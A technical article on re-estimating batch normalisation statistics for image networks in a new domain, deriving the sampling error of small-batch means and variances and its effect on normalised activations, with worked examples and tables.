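# Estimating normalisation statistics for a new domain from small batches

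## Normalisation statistics and what changes in a new domain

Many image-recognition networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each internal feature so that it has a mean near zero and a variance near one over the training data. After training, the means and variances used for this step stay fixed. When images come from a different camera, hospital or season, these values no longer fit and accuracy can fall sharply. A common remedy is to compute new means and variances from a few of the new images, which requires no labels or retraining. These estimates reflect the new domain, but when they come from only eight images, for example, they are noisier than the values they replace.

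### The batch normalisation formula

Most of these networks are built from convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters over their input. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a certain pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, occurs at each position. The first layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used as a standard test model, has 64 channels.

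Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed normalising each channel separately. For a value x in the channel, the layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance. Each channel also has a scale γ and a shift β, which training adjusts along with the weights. Without them, every channel would have mean zero and variance one, even if other values suited the next layer better. Training can also set them to undo the normalisation if that works best.

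The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It is usually 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵ in some larger models (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*). It makes no practical difference in most channels, but in a channel with a variance of only 0.001, an ε of 10⁻³ doubles the quantity under the square root and shrinks the normalised values by 29%.

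In a convolutional layer, each channel's mean and variance are computed over every grid position in every image, so eight images with a 7 × 7 grid give 392 values per channel. The batch size n is still 8, because it counts images. Neighbouring positions in an image resemble each other, so these 392 values hold less information than 392 values from separate images would.

During training the network processes images in small groups, or mini-batches, and the layer computes μ and σ² from the current mini-batch. Computing them from the whole training set would take far too long, because the weights change at every step and every image would have to pass through the network again. Using the mini-batch also lets the gradient, which determines which way each weight should move, account for how the statistics change with the weights. If the gradient calculation treats the mean as a constant, training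 may add a number b to every value in a channel to reduce the loss. But the channel's mean also rises by b, so subtracting the mean removes b and the loss doesn't change. Training can then keep increasing b without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw this happen when they computed the statistics outside the gradient step.

If a trained network still used mini-batch statistics, its prediction for an image would depend on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend on the input alone, so their finished network uses one mean and one variance per channel, averaged over many training mini-batches. Software libraries usually keep a moving average instead, in which each new mini-batch contributes a small fraction and older contributions fade. With μ and σ² fixed, the whole step multiplies x by one constant and adds another.

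### One channel under a shift

A domain is a body of data with its own distribution, such as daytime street photographs or X-rays from one make of scanner. The training data form the source domain and the new data the target domain. The most relevant case here is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes, pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but the relation between inputs and labels does not, pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). For example, fog changes how a bus looks but not its label. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change, as when a hospital model moves to a region where the disease is more common. Label shift can change a channel's mean too, even if each image looks just as it did in training.

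Take a channel that had mean 2 and variance 4 on the training data, with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε. In the target domain its mean is 5 and its variance 1. With the stored values, the layer computes (x − 2)/2, and the target data come out with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, where the next layer had always received 0 and 1. In general, if z is the value that correct normalisation would give, the stored values give

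(σₜ/σₛ) · z + (μₜ − μₛ)/σₛ

which for this channel is 0.5z + 1.5.

The consequences depend on the next layer, which in most convolutional networks is a rectified linear unit that sets negative values to zero. If the channel's values follow a normal distribution, the unit set half of them to zero in training. In the new domain, zero lies three standard deviations below the mean, so the unit lets 99.9% of the values through. A feature that used to split the images in half is now active for nearly all of them. With the target domain's own mean and variance, the normalisation layer would compute (x − 5)/1, and its output would again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

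In practice nobody knows the values 5 and 1. Suppose four target images are at hand and, to keep the arithmetic short, each supplies one value: 4.2, 5.9, 5.1 and 6.4. Their mean is 5.4 and their variance 0.695. That makes three pairs of numbers for the same channel, which are easy to confuse:

| Term | Symbols | Source | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | μₛ, σₛ² | Training data | 2 and 4 |
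| Target moments | μₜ, σₜ² | The whole target distribution; unknown in practice | 5 and 1 |
| Batch estimates | m, s² | The n target images at hand | 5.4 and 0.695 |

The variance s² divides by the number of values, not by one fewer. The sampling error is the gap between the batch estimates and the target moments, here 0.4 for the mean and −0.305 for the variance. The activation error is its effect on a normalised value. For another target image with x = 4, the normalised value is −1 with the target moments, −1.68 with the batch estimates and +1 with the stored statistics. The activation error is therefore −0.68 with the batch estimates and 2 with the stored statistics, which also give the wrong sign. Four images were enough to reduce the error here because the shift was large. With a small shift, they could easily have increased it.

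Real networks show such shifts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, took mini-batches of 64 images from two collections with the same classes, Caltech-256 and Bing image search. They passed each mini-batch through a trained network and recorded the means and variances of one layer. A linear classifier given these statistics could identify almost perfectly which collection a mini-batch came from. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured the distance between source and target statistics for many kinds of image damage and found that the error rate tends to rise with this distance.

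Even perfect target moments would not undo every shift, because they correct only each channel's mean and variance. The shape of a channel's distribution and the correlations between channels may also change. Nado and colleagues found that re-normalisation brought the covariances near the end of a small network closer to those of the training data, but did not make them equal. Correcting the correlations as well would take far more data. A mini-batch usually holds fewer images than a layer has features, so its covariance matrix has no inverse, as Li and colleagues point out.

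### From whole target sets to the batch at hand

Ioffe and Szegedy suggested in the conclusion of their 2015 paper that a network might generalise to new data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances". Li and colleagues turned this into a method, Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN). They hypothesised that the weights store information about the labels, while the normalisation statistics store information specific to the domain. AdaBN therefore keeps the weights, γ and β unchanged. It passes all target images through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance over them, and replaces the stored statistics with these values.

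Sampling error was a minor concern in that setting because the target sets were large. The Bing collection has 121,730 images. One target set of satellite photographs had only 113 images, but each measured more than 6,000 × 6,000 pixels and the task was to label every pixel. AdaBN is still used as a baseline ten years later. In *Tempora* (2026), a benchmark that scores methods under time limits, it reaches 77.19%, compared with 61.32% for the unadapted network.

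A deployed system rarely has the whole target set in advance. Nado and colleagues observed that large services already group incoming images into batches because graphics processors run more efficiently that way, so a small unlabelled sample of the current data is available shortly before each prediction. Their method, prediction-time batch normalisation, computes m and s² from each batch and uses them to normalise the images in that batch. This requires changing only one line of code, but it makes each prediction depend on the rest of the batch again, a drawback that fixed statistics had removed. Nado and colleagues found that the network retains most of the benefit if it reuses the estimates from the first batch for later batches from the same domain.

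Schneider and colleagues developed the same idea at the same time and focused on the number of images, testing batches of 1 to 50,000. For small batches, they mixed the new estimates with the stored statistics. In their formulas, μₜ is the batch mean, written m above.

Both methods belong to test-time adaptation, which means changing a trained model during use with only unlabelled test data. Many later methods also update weights, but a large share of them still begin by replacing the stored statistics with batch estimates.

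### The benchmarks

Most measurements of these methods come from three sets of artificially corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain much smaller images in 10 and 100 classes.

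The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 corruptions, one divides the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these ratios times 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average.

An unadapted ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, with 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for glass blur. Its error rate is lower. Schneider and colleagues found that the same network misclassifies 60.8% of the corrupted images, so for this model one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 percentage points of error. Other papers report the error rate at the highest severity only, and those figures can't be compared directly with mCE. Maharana and colleagues, for example, give 82.0% for an unadapted ResNet-50.

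These benchmarks suit batch estimates well because all images in a test set share one corruption at one severity, and in the standard protocol the classes are well mixed. Footage from a car's camera is less suitable because it contains long runs of nearly identical frames, and the weather changes along the way.

### Which networks depend on stored statistics today

Other normalisation layers use the same formula but take the mean and variance over different sets of values. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) describes four types in this way. The counts below are for a layer with 8 images, 64 channels and a 14 × 14 grid.

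| Layer | Values that share one mean and variance | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all images | 1,568 |
| Layer normalisation | One image, all channels | 12,544 |
| Instance normalisation | One image, one channel | 196 |
| Group normalisation (32 groups) | One image, a group of 2 channels | 392 |

Layer, instance and group normalisation are forms of per-sample normalisation, which computes means and variances from each image separately, in the same way in training and in use. A network that uses only these kinds of normalisation has no stored means and variances to go out of date. It can still lose accuracy in a new domain for other reasons.

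Transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many vision models, typically use layer normalisation, so the problem of estimating statistics for a new domain does not arise and the remedy does not apply. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that methods based on batch statistics do not carry over directly to transformers. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) reports running the standard code of Tent and EATA, two methods that adjust γ and β in batch normalisation layers, on four networks with layer normalisation. The code found no parameters to adjust and left the networks unchanged.

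In 2020 Schneider and colleagues wrote that almost all leading image-recognition models contained batch normalisation. That is no longer true, but networks with batch normalisation remain common where models must be small and fast. The best-known example is the YOLO family of object detectors, which adopted batch normalisation in its second version in 2017 and kept it in widely used later versions such as YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. *YOLO26* (2025), a review of the family, lists driving, robotics, surveillance, medical imaging, agriculture and manufacturing among the uses of real-time detection. In several of these, the site, camera or weather routinely changes.

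Hardware is probably part of the reason. *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026) describes an accelerator for vehicles that cannot compute the means, variances and square roots that layer normalisation needs for every input. To run a transformer on it, the engineers had to substitute a cruder function. Batch normalisation with stored statistics needs only a multiplication and an addition, which such a chip can do. But the same limitation would rule out prediction-time batch normalisation on the chip unless another processor computed the new statistics and loaded them as constants.

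## The error in a mean and variance computed from n examples

In the example above, four target images gave a mean of 5.4 and a variance of 0.695, while the target domain's true values were 5 and 1. Four other images would have given different estimates. The typical error of these estimates depends on the number of images and, for the variance, also on the shape of the channel's distribution.

The formulas below are for one channel and assume n values x₁, …, xₙ drawn independently from the target distribution, one from each image. A convolutional layer gets many correlated values from each image, which changes the value of n to use.

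### The mean

The batch mean is m = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. Each value has expectation μₜ, so m does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate of μₜ. The mean of a single batch can be too high or too low, but these errors average towards zero over many batches.

The variances of independent values add up, so the sum of n values has variance nσₜ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

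Var(m) = σₜ²/n

The typical error of the mean is the square root of this, σₜ/√n. In the example σₜ is 1, so four images give a typical error of 0.5, close to the actual error of 0.4. Halving the typical error takes four times as many images. The formula holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

### The variance and its divisor

The variance estimate s² measures the spread of the values around their own mean m, because μₜ is unknown. But m is the point from which the squared distances have the smallest possible sum. The spread around any other point is larger, and this includes the true mean. The exact relation is

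(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μₜ)² = s² + (m − μₜ)²

For the four images, the left side is 0.855 and the right side is 0.695 + 0.4², which is also 0.855. Over many batches, the left side averages σₜ² and the last term averages Var(m) = σₜ²/n. Therefore

E[s²] = σₜ² − σₜ²/n = ((n − 1)/n) · σₜ²

as the lecture notes in Iowa State University's *Sample Moments* also derive. On average s² reaches only 7/8 of the true variance with eight images and half of it with two. With a single value it is always zero.

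Bessel's correction removes this bias by dividing the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n. The corrected estimate, u², equals s² · n/(n − 1) and has expectation σₜ². For the four images, it is 0.927.

In batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy divide the sum of squared deviations by n when they normalise a training mini-batch, but by n − 1 (Bessel's correction) for the variances that they average for the finished network. The two estimates are almost identical with thousands of values per channel, but differ by 14% with eight independent values.

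### How widely the variance estimate scatters

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single batch. We can find out how far by writing u² as the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2 over all pairs of values. Eight images form 28 pairs. The variance of an average depends on the covariances of its terms, which here fall into three cases. The fourth central moment, μ₄, is the expectation of (x − μₜ)⁴.

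| Two pairs have in common | Covariance of their terms |
|---|---|
| No image | 0 |
| One image | (μ₄ − σₜ⁴)/4 |
| Both images (a pair with itself) | (μ₄ + σₜ⁴)/2 |

Each pair shares exactly one image with 2(n − 2) other pairs. Adding everything up gives the exact result that appears in Random Services' *The Sample Variance*, a chapter of an online textbook, and in Benhamou (2018), *A few properties of sample variance*:

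Var(u²) = (1/n) · [μ₄ − ((n − 3)/(n − 1)) · σₜ⁴]

For s², multiply this by ((n − 1)/n)².

The formula is easier to read in terms of the kurtosis κ = μ₄/σₜ⁴, which measures how much rare, extreme values contribute to a distribution. Dividing by σₜ⁴ gives the variance of the relative error:

Var(u²)/σₜ⁴ = (κ − 1)/n + 2/(n(n − 1))

The first term would remain even if the true mean were known. The second comes from estimating the mean from the same values, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. For a normal distribution, κ is 3 and the two terms combine into 2/(n − 1). With eight values, the terms are 0.25 and 0.036, so the standard deviation of u² is 53% of the variance it estimates.

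The error is quite different for other distributions. If the values are spread evenly over an interval, κ is 1.8 and the figure at n = 8 falls to 37%. For an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, κ is 9 and the figure is 102%. It takes 29 exponential values to estimate a variance as precisely as eight Gaussian ones.

The formula also requires a finite fourth moment. Giles (2013), in *whats variance of sample variance*, points out that Student's t distribution with v degrees of freedom has a kth moment only if v is greater than k. With v = 4, for example, the variance exists but the fourth moment doesn't, so the sampling variance of u² is infinite. Activations computed from ordinary images are bounded, so their fourth moment is finite, but it can still be very large in a channel that a few rare images dominate.

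### Why the standard deviation stays too small

The layer divides by a standard deviation, which remains biased after Bessel's correction because the square root curve flattens as it rises. Underestimating the variance therefore lowers the standard deviation by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Suppose two batches give variances of 0.5 and 1.5 when the true variance is 1. The variances average exactly 1, but their square roots, 0.707 and 1.225, average only 0.966. Jensen's inequality gives the general result that E[u] ≤ σₜ for every distribution.

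The more the variance estimate u² varies between samples, the further u falls below σₜ on average. If the variation is moderate, the shortfall is about Var(u²)/(8σₜ⁴) as a fraction of σₜ. For eight Gaussian values, this is (2/7)/8, or 3.6%.

For Gaussian data there is an exact factor, called c₄, such that E[u] = c₄σₜ:

c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) · Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At n = 8, c₄ is 0.965, so the exact shortfall is 3.5%. The factor comes from industrial quality control, where inspectors also work with small samples. SAS's *SCHART Statement*, the manual page for a control-chart program, describes dividing each sample's standard deviation by c₄ before averaging the results.

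A layer that uses s underestimates the standard deviation on average, because of both the divisor n and the square root. The expected value of its estimate is √((n − 1)/n) · c₄ · σₜ, which at n = 8 is 0.903σₜ, or 9.7% too small.

### Removing bias can add error

Correcting all of this bias can increase the total error. An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and multiplying the estimate by a number above 1 to remove a downward bias also multiplies its random scatter.

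Suppose one divides the sum of squares by some number d. For Gaussian data, the mean squared error relative to σₜ⁴ is

2(n − 1)/d² + ((n − 1)/d − 1)²

The minimum is at d = n + 1, a larger divisor than either of the usual ones. With eight values:

| Divisor | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Bessel) | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 8 | −12.5% | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| 9 | −22.2% | 0.173 | 0.222 |

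The unbiased estimate is the worst of the three. The best divisor is even larger for distributions with heavier tails, about 14 for eight values drawn from an exponential distribution. Mixing batch estimates with stored statistics also accepts some bias in exchange for less scatter.

Dividing by 9 minimises the squared error, but it is not necessarily the right choice for a normalisation layer. Squared error penalises a variance estimate that is 0.5 too low as much as one that is 0.5 too high. The layer divides by the standard deviation, so an estimate near zero does far more harm than one that is somewhat too high.

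The choice of divisor or correction hardly affects the error in the standard deviation itself. At n = 8, the root mean squared error is 26.4% of σₜ with a divisor of either 8 or 7, and 27.2% after a full correction by c₄. Most of the error is random, so no constant factor can remove it.

### Gaussian channels in numbers

For Gaussian values, the ratio ns²/σₜ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent standard normal values. Its mean is n − 1 and its variance is 2(n − 1) (Random Services). Dividing its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles by n gives the range in which the variance estimate's ratio to the true variance, s²/σₜ², falls in 95% of batches.

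The last column below uses cut-off points that the US standards agency NIST publishes. The upper ones are in the University of Pittsburgh's *Chi-Squared Critical Value Table* and the lower ones in Wessa (2026), *Lower-tail critical values of the χ²-distribution with ν degrees of freedom*.

| n | Typical error of the mean, as a share of σₜ | Bias of the standard deviation, divisor n | Bias of the standard deviation, divisor n − 1 | 95% range of s²/σₜ² |
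|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | −43.6% | −20.2% | 0.0005 to 2.51 |
| 4 | 50% | −20.2% | −7.9% | 0.05 to 2.34 |
| 8 | 35% | −9.7% | −3.5% | 0.21 to 2.00 |
| 16 | 25% | −4.8% | −1.7% | 0.39 to 1.72 |
| 32 | 18% | −2.4% | −0.8% | 0.55 to 1.51 |
| 64 | 12.5% | −1.2% | −0.4% | 0.67 to 1.36 |

The bias shrinks as 1/n, but the random error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 32 values the bias is negligible, but the estimated variance may still be 50% too high or too low.

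The lower ends of the ranges are more worrying. With four values, one batch in 40 gives a variance below about a twentieth of the true value, and dividing by its square root makes the channel's values more than four times too large. In a layer with 64 Gaussian channels and a batch of eight, about three channels on average fall outside the 95% range.

Low estimates are also more common than high ones. For Gaussian data with n = 8, s² falls below the true variance in 67% of batches, or 57% with Bessel's correction. A few batches give a variance that is much too high, so the distribution of s² is skewed. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, its skewness is √(8/(n − 1)), which is 1.07 at n = 8, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution.

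The same distribution also gives a confidence interval for the unknown variance, based on an observed estimate. The interval extends from ns² divided by the upper cut-off point to ns² divided by the lower one. For the four images in the example, ns² is 2.78 and the cut-off points are 9.348 and 0.216, so the 95% interval for σₜ² runs from 0.30 to 12.9. This interval includes both the true value of 1 and the stored value of 4, so these images alone can't show whether the channel's variance has changed. The change in the mean is much clearer, since the estimate of 5.4 is about seven standard errors from the stored value of 2.

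### Skewed channels: the two errors move together

With Gaussian data, the error in the mean carries no information about the error in the variance. Benhamou gives a proof, simplified from one published in 1942, that this independence holds for the normal distribution and no other. In general, the covariance of the two estimates is

Cov(m, u²) = μ₃/n

where μ₃ is the third central moment, the expectation of (x − μₜ)³. For s² the covariance is smaller by the factor (n − 1)/n. The third moment is positive if the distribution has a long tail of high values, as with a feature that responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few.

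The covariance shrinks as n grows, but so do the errors themselves, so the correlation hardly changes:

Corr(m, u²) = μ₃ / (σₜ · √(μ₄ − σₜ⁴(n − 3)/(n − 1)))

For an exponential channel with mean 1, the variance is 1, μ₃ is 2 and μ₄ is 9. The correlation between the errors in the estimated mean and variance is 0.69 with eight values and approaches 0.71 as the number of values grows. A larger batch therefore makes both errors smaller but not less correlated.

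In such a channel, a batch that contains one of the rare high values overestimates both the mean and the variance, while a batch with none underestimates both. In the second case, when a later image produces a strong response, the layer subtracts too little from its value and divides by too small a number. Both errors make the normalised value of that image too large.

In a symmetric channel, μ₃ is zero, so m and s² are uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. For example, if a channel takes only the values +1 and −1, with equal probability, then s² = 1 − m² in every batch, so the mean determines the variance.

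### A channel that is usually zero

The Gaussian table can be far too optimistic for a feature that few images contain. Take a channel that is 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest. Its target moments are μₜ = 1 and σₜ² = 9, and its kurtosis is 8.1. In a batch of eight, everything depends on how many images contain the feature:

| Images with the feature | Share of batches | m | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
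| 0 | 43.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 1.25 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 3 or more | 3.8% | 3.75 or more | mostly 23 to 25 |

The average of s² is 7.875, which matches the formula at exactly 7/8 of the true variance of 9, but each of these outcomes is either zero or well above 9.

| At n = 8 | Gaussian channel | Usually-zero channel |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the mean, as a share of σₜ | 35% | 35% |
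| Standard deviation of s², as a share of σₜ² | 47% | 84% |
| Bias of the standard deviation, divisor n | −9.7% | −30.2% |
| Batches with s²/σₜ² between 0.21 and 2.00 | 95% | 38% |

The last row is a little strict, because it excludes batches with two such images, which are only just above the upper limit, at 2.08. Including them would raise the share to 53%. The typical error of the mean is the same in both channels because it depends only on σₜ and n.

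When the variance estimate is zero, the layer divides by √ε alone. With ε = 10⁻³, the next image that contains the feature gets a normalised value of 10/√0.001, or 316. With the target moments, the value would be (10 − 1)/3 = 3. Real channels are rarely this extreme, because their background values vary a little and each image covers many grid positions. But an estimate equal to a small background variance is still much too low.

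If one image in ten has the feature, the chance that a batch of n images contains none with it is 0.9ⁿ. This falls quickly as the batch grows, from 19% for 16 images to 3.4% for 32 and 0.1% for 64. If only one image in a hundred has the feature, a batch of 64 still has a 53% chance of containing none with it.

The problem is hard to detect from a small batch. In the 43% of batches without the feature, the channel looks constant. In the others, the measured kurtosis is still below the true value of 8.1, because the kurtosis of eight values cannot exceed 43/7, about 6.1, which it reaches when seven values are equal and one differs. The training data are a better guide to which channels have heavy tails, as long as the shift has not changed the shape of their distributions too much.

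## The resulting error in a normalised activation

The normalisation layer shifts activations by the estimated mean and scales them using the estimated variance, so sampling errors in these estimates affect the next layer only through the normalised activations. The effect grows with the distance of an image's activation from the mean. In small batches, it also depends heavily on whether the image was in the batch used to compute the estimates.

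The formulas below again assume that each image supplies one value per channel and that these values are independent.

### A shift and a scale error

Let z = (x − μₜ)/σₜ be the normalised value that the target moments would give, and ẑ = (x − m)/s the one that the layer computes from the batch estimates. The constants ε, γ and β come in later. If δ = (m − μₜ)/σₜ is the error in the mean, measured in standard deviations, substituting x = μₜ + σₜz gives

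ẑ = (σₜ/s) · (z − δ)

The activation error is ẑ − z. The formula is exact, and a similar one links any two sets of normalisation statistics. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive the same linear relation in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* for networks that forecast prices and electricity loads.

In the example with four images, δ is 0.4 and σₜ/s is 1/0.834, or 1.20. For another image with z = −1, the formula gives 1.20 × (−1.4) = −1.68, as before.

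If s is close to σₜ, we can write s = σₜ(1 + η) and ignore products of small errors:

ẑ − z ≈ −δ − ηz

The first term shifts every image normalised with these estimates by the same amount. The second is proportional to z, so it is zero for an image at the channel's mean and has three times the magnitude of η for an image three standard deviations away. If s is too small, η is negative and the normalised values are too spread out.

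Neither error changes the order of the images within a channel, because ẑ always rises with x. But every channel has its own δ and η, and the next layer adds up many channels.

### The average size of the error

The variance of δ is 1/n for any distribution. For η, we need the scatter of the standard deviation. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, show that in large batches s is approximately normal, with variance (μ₄ − σₜ⁴)/(4σₜ²n). Dividing by σₜ² gives (κ − 1)/(4n) for the variance of η, which is 1/(2n) for Gaussian values. The two errors are independent in a Gaussian channel, so their squares simply add up:

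E[(ẑ − z)²] ≈ (1 + z²/2)/n

For a batch of eight, this gives:

| Correct value z | Mean squared error | Typical error at n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/n | 0.35 |
| ±1 | 1.5/n | 0.43 |
| ±2 | 3/n | 0.61 |
| ±3 | 5.5/n | 0.83 |

Since z² averages 1, the mean squared error over all images is 1.5/n. Two thirds of it comes from estimating the mean and one third from estimating the standard deviation.

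In a skewed channel, the errors in the mean and variance move together, which adds a term that is linear in z:

E[(ẑ − z)²] ≈ [1 + (μ₃/σₜ³) · z + (κ − 1) · z²/4]/n

For an exponential channel, the mean squared error is (1 + 2z + 2z²)/n. At z = 3 this is 25/n, compared with 5.5/n for a Gaussian channel. The average over all images only doubles, to 3/n. Most of the extra error therefore falls on the few images with a strong response, often the ones the feature is meant to detect.

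These approximations require σₜ/s to be close to 1. In very small batches it often isn't, and the result then depends on how the layer uses the batch.

### Images outside the batch

Suppose a system estimates the statistics from one batch and keeps them to normalise later images from the same domain.

For such an image, x is independent of m and s. In a Gaussian channel, the difference x − m has variance σₜ²(1 + 1/n), which combines the scatter of the image's own value with that of the mean. Dividing by u, the standard deviation with divisor n − 1, gives

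(x − m)/u = √(1 + 1/n) · tₙ₋₁

where tₙ₋₁ is a variable with Student's t distribution and n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a normal one but has heavier tails, especially with few degrees of freedom. Statisticians use the same ratio to calculate prediction intervals, the ranges in which the next observation is likely to fall.

The variance of a t variable with v degrees of freedom is v/(v − 2) if v is greater than 2, and infinite if v is 1 or 2. The normalised value of an outside image therefore has infinite variance if the batch contains two or three images. With four or more images, the variance is (n² − 1)/(n(n − 3)) with Bessel's correction and (n + 1)/(n − 3) without it. Without the correction, the variance is 5 for four images, 1.8 for eight, 1.31 for 16 and 1.14 for 32, compared with about 1 for the values the next layer received in training.

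The variance is infinite because batches whose values happen to lie very close together are common enough, and the resulting activations large enough, that the average squared activation does not converge as more batches are drawn. Each individual activation is still finite. The problem does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, because two or three nearly equal values can occur in any channel with a smooth distribution. It also occurs with real activations, which are bounded, because it comes from dividing by a number near zero.

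Extreme values are frequent even where the variance is finite. With four images and divisor n, about 3% of outside images get a normalised value beyond ±5, compared with fewer than one in a million with the target moments.

### Images inside the batch

Prediction-time batch normalisation normalises each image with statistics computed from a batch that includes that image (self-inclusion). An image with an extreme value pulls the mean towards that value and raises the variance, and both effects reduce the magnitude of its normalised value.

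It puts a hard limit on the output. With divisor n, the normalised values in a batch always add up to 0 and their squares add up to n. If one of them is a, the other n − 1 must add up to −a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. So a² + a²/(n − 1) cannot exceed n, and therefore

|ẑ| ≤ √(n − 1)

Summers and Dinneen (2019) prove this bound in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* and point out that no such limit applies when a network uses stored statistics.

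In the smallest batches, the bound largely determines the normalised values. A single value always becomes 0, though a convolutional layer can still work with one image because the image supplies values at many grid positions. Two distinct values always become +1 and −1, whether they were 5.0 and 5.1 or 5 and 500, so normalisation preserves only which was larger. With four values, no normalised value can exceed 1.73 in magnitude, although 8% of the values in a Gaussian channel should.

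Normalising four Gaussian values with their own mean and standard deviation also changes their distribution from a bell curve to a uniform one between −1.73 and 1.73. The four normalised values sum to 0 and their squares sum to 4, so they define a point on a sphere in three dimensions, and Gaussian data cover this sphere evenly. Archimedes showed that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so each normalised value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

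A formula connects the inside and outside cases. Singh and Shrivastava (2019), in *EvalNorm*, split the batch mean and variance into the contribution of one example and that of its companions. Let w be the value that the image would get if only its n − 1 companions supplied the statistics. With one value per image, their equations reduce to

ẑ = w · √((n − 1)/(n + w²))

For small w, ẑ is nearly proportional to w, but it levels off at √(n − 1) as w grows. In the usually-zero channel from the previous section, if exactly one image in a batch of eight has the feature, its normalised value is √7, or 2.65, close to the correct value of 3. If the same image is instead normalised with statistics from an earlier batch without the feature, its value is 316, as calculated in that section.

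The errors in the two cases are also in opposite directions for less extreme images. In a Gaussian channel with n = 8, an image whose correct normalised value is 3 gets at most 2.65 if it is in the batch. If it is outside the batch, it gets 3.61 on average, because σₜ/s averages 1.20.

### The exact error under self-inclusion

Self-inclusion makes it possible to calculate the mean squared error exactly. Averaged over the images in one batch, it is

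(1/n) Σ(ẑᵢ − zᵢ)² = (1/n) Σẑᵢ² − (2/n) Σẑᵢzᵢ + (1/n) Σzᵢ²

The first term on the right is 1, since the squares of the normalised values add up to n. The last term is 1 on average. For the middle term, we can solve the formula for ẑ to get zᵢ = (s/σₜ)ẑᵢ + δ. The part with δ vanishes because the ẑᵢ add up to 0, which leaves 2s/σₜ. The expected error is therefore

2 − 2E[s]/σₜ

This holds for any distribution as long as s is never zero. For Gaussian values and n ≥ 2, it becomes

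2 − 2c₄ · √((n − 1)/n)

where c₄ is the correction factor for the standard deviation from the previous section. The error is exactly twice the relative bias of the standard deviation with divisor n, so at n = 8 a bias of 9.7% means a mean squared error of 0.195.

The table compares it with the exact error for outside images, also with divisor n and Gaussian values.

| n | Inside the batch | Outside the batch | Approximation 1.5/n | Largest possible value inside |
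|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | infinite | 0.750 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.404 | 2.808 | 0.375 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.195 | 0.393 | 0.188 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 3.87 |
| 32 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 5.57 |

A layer that outputs 0 for every image has a mean squared error of 1, because z² averages 1. With two images, self-inclusion does only slightly better than this baseline. With four, normalising images from outside the batch does much worse, mainly because of a few huge values.

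The approximation 1.5/n is accurate to within 4% for images inside the batch when n is at least 8, but at n = 8 it gives less than half of the true error for images outside the batch. By n = 32, the two cases hardly differ. Nado and colleagues found that a network can reuse the estimates from its first batch with little loss in performance, but their batches had 500 images, for which 1.5/n is only 0.003. Their finding does not apply to a first batch of four or eight images.

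### Four values by hand

The four images of the example, with m = 5.4 and s = 0.834, show what self-inclusion does to each value in a batch.

| x | Correct value (x − 5)/1 | Batch value (x − 5.4)/0.834 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | −0.80 | −1.44 | −0.64 |
| 5.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 5.1 | 0.10 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| 6.4 | 1.40 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

All four errors are negative because m is too high. They differ because s is too small, which pushes low values further down but partly offsets the shift in high ones. The mean squared error is 0.19, less than half the expected 0.40 for a batch of four.

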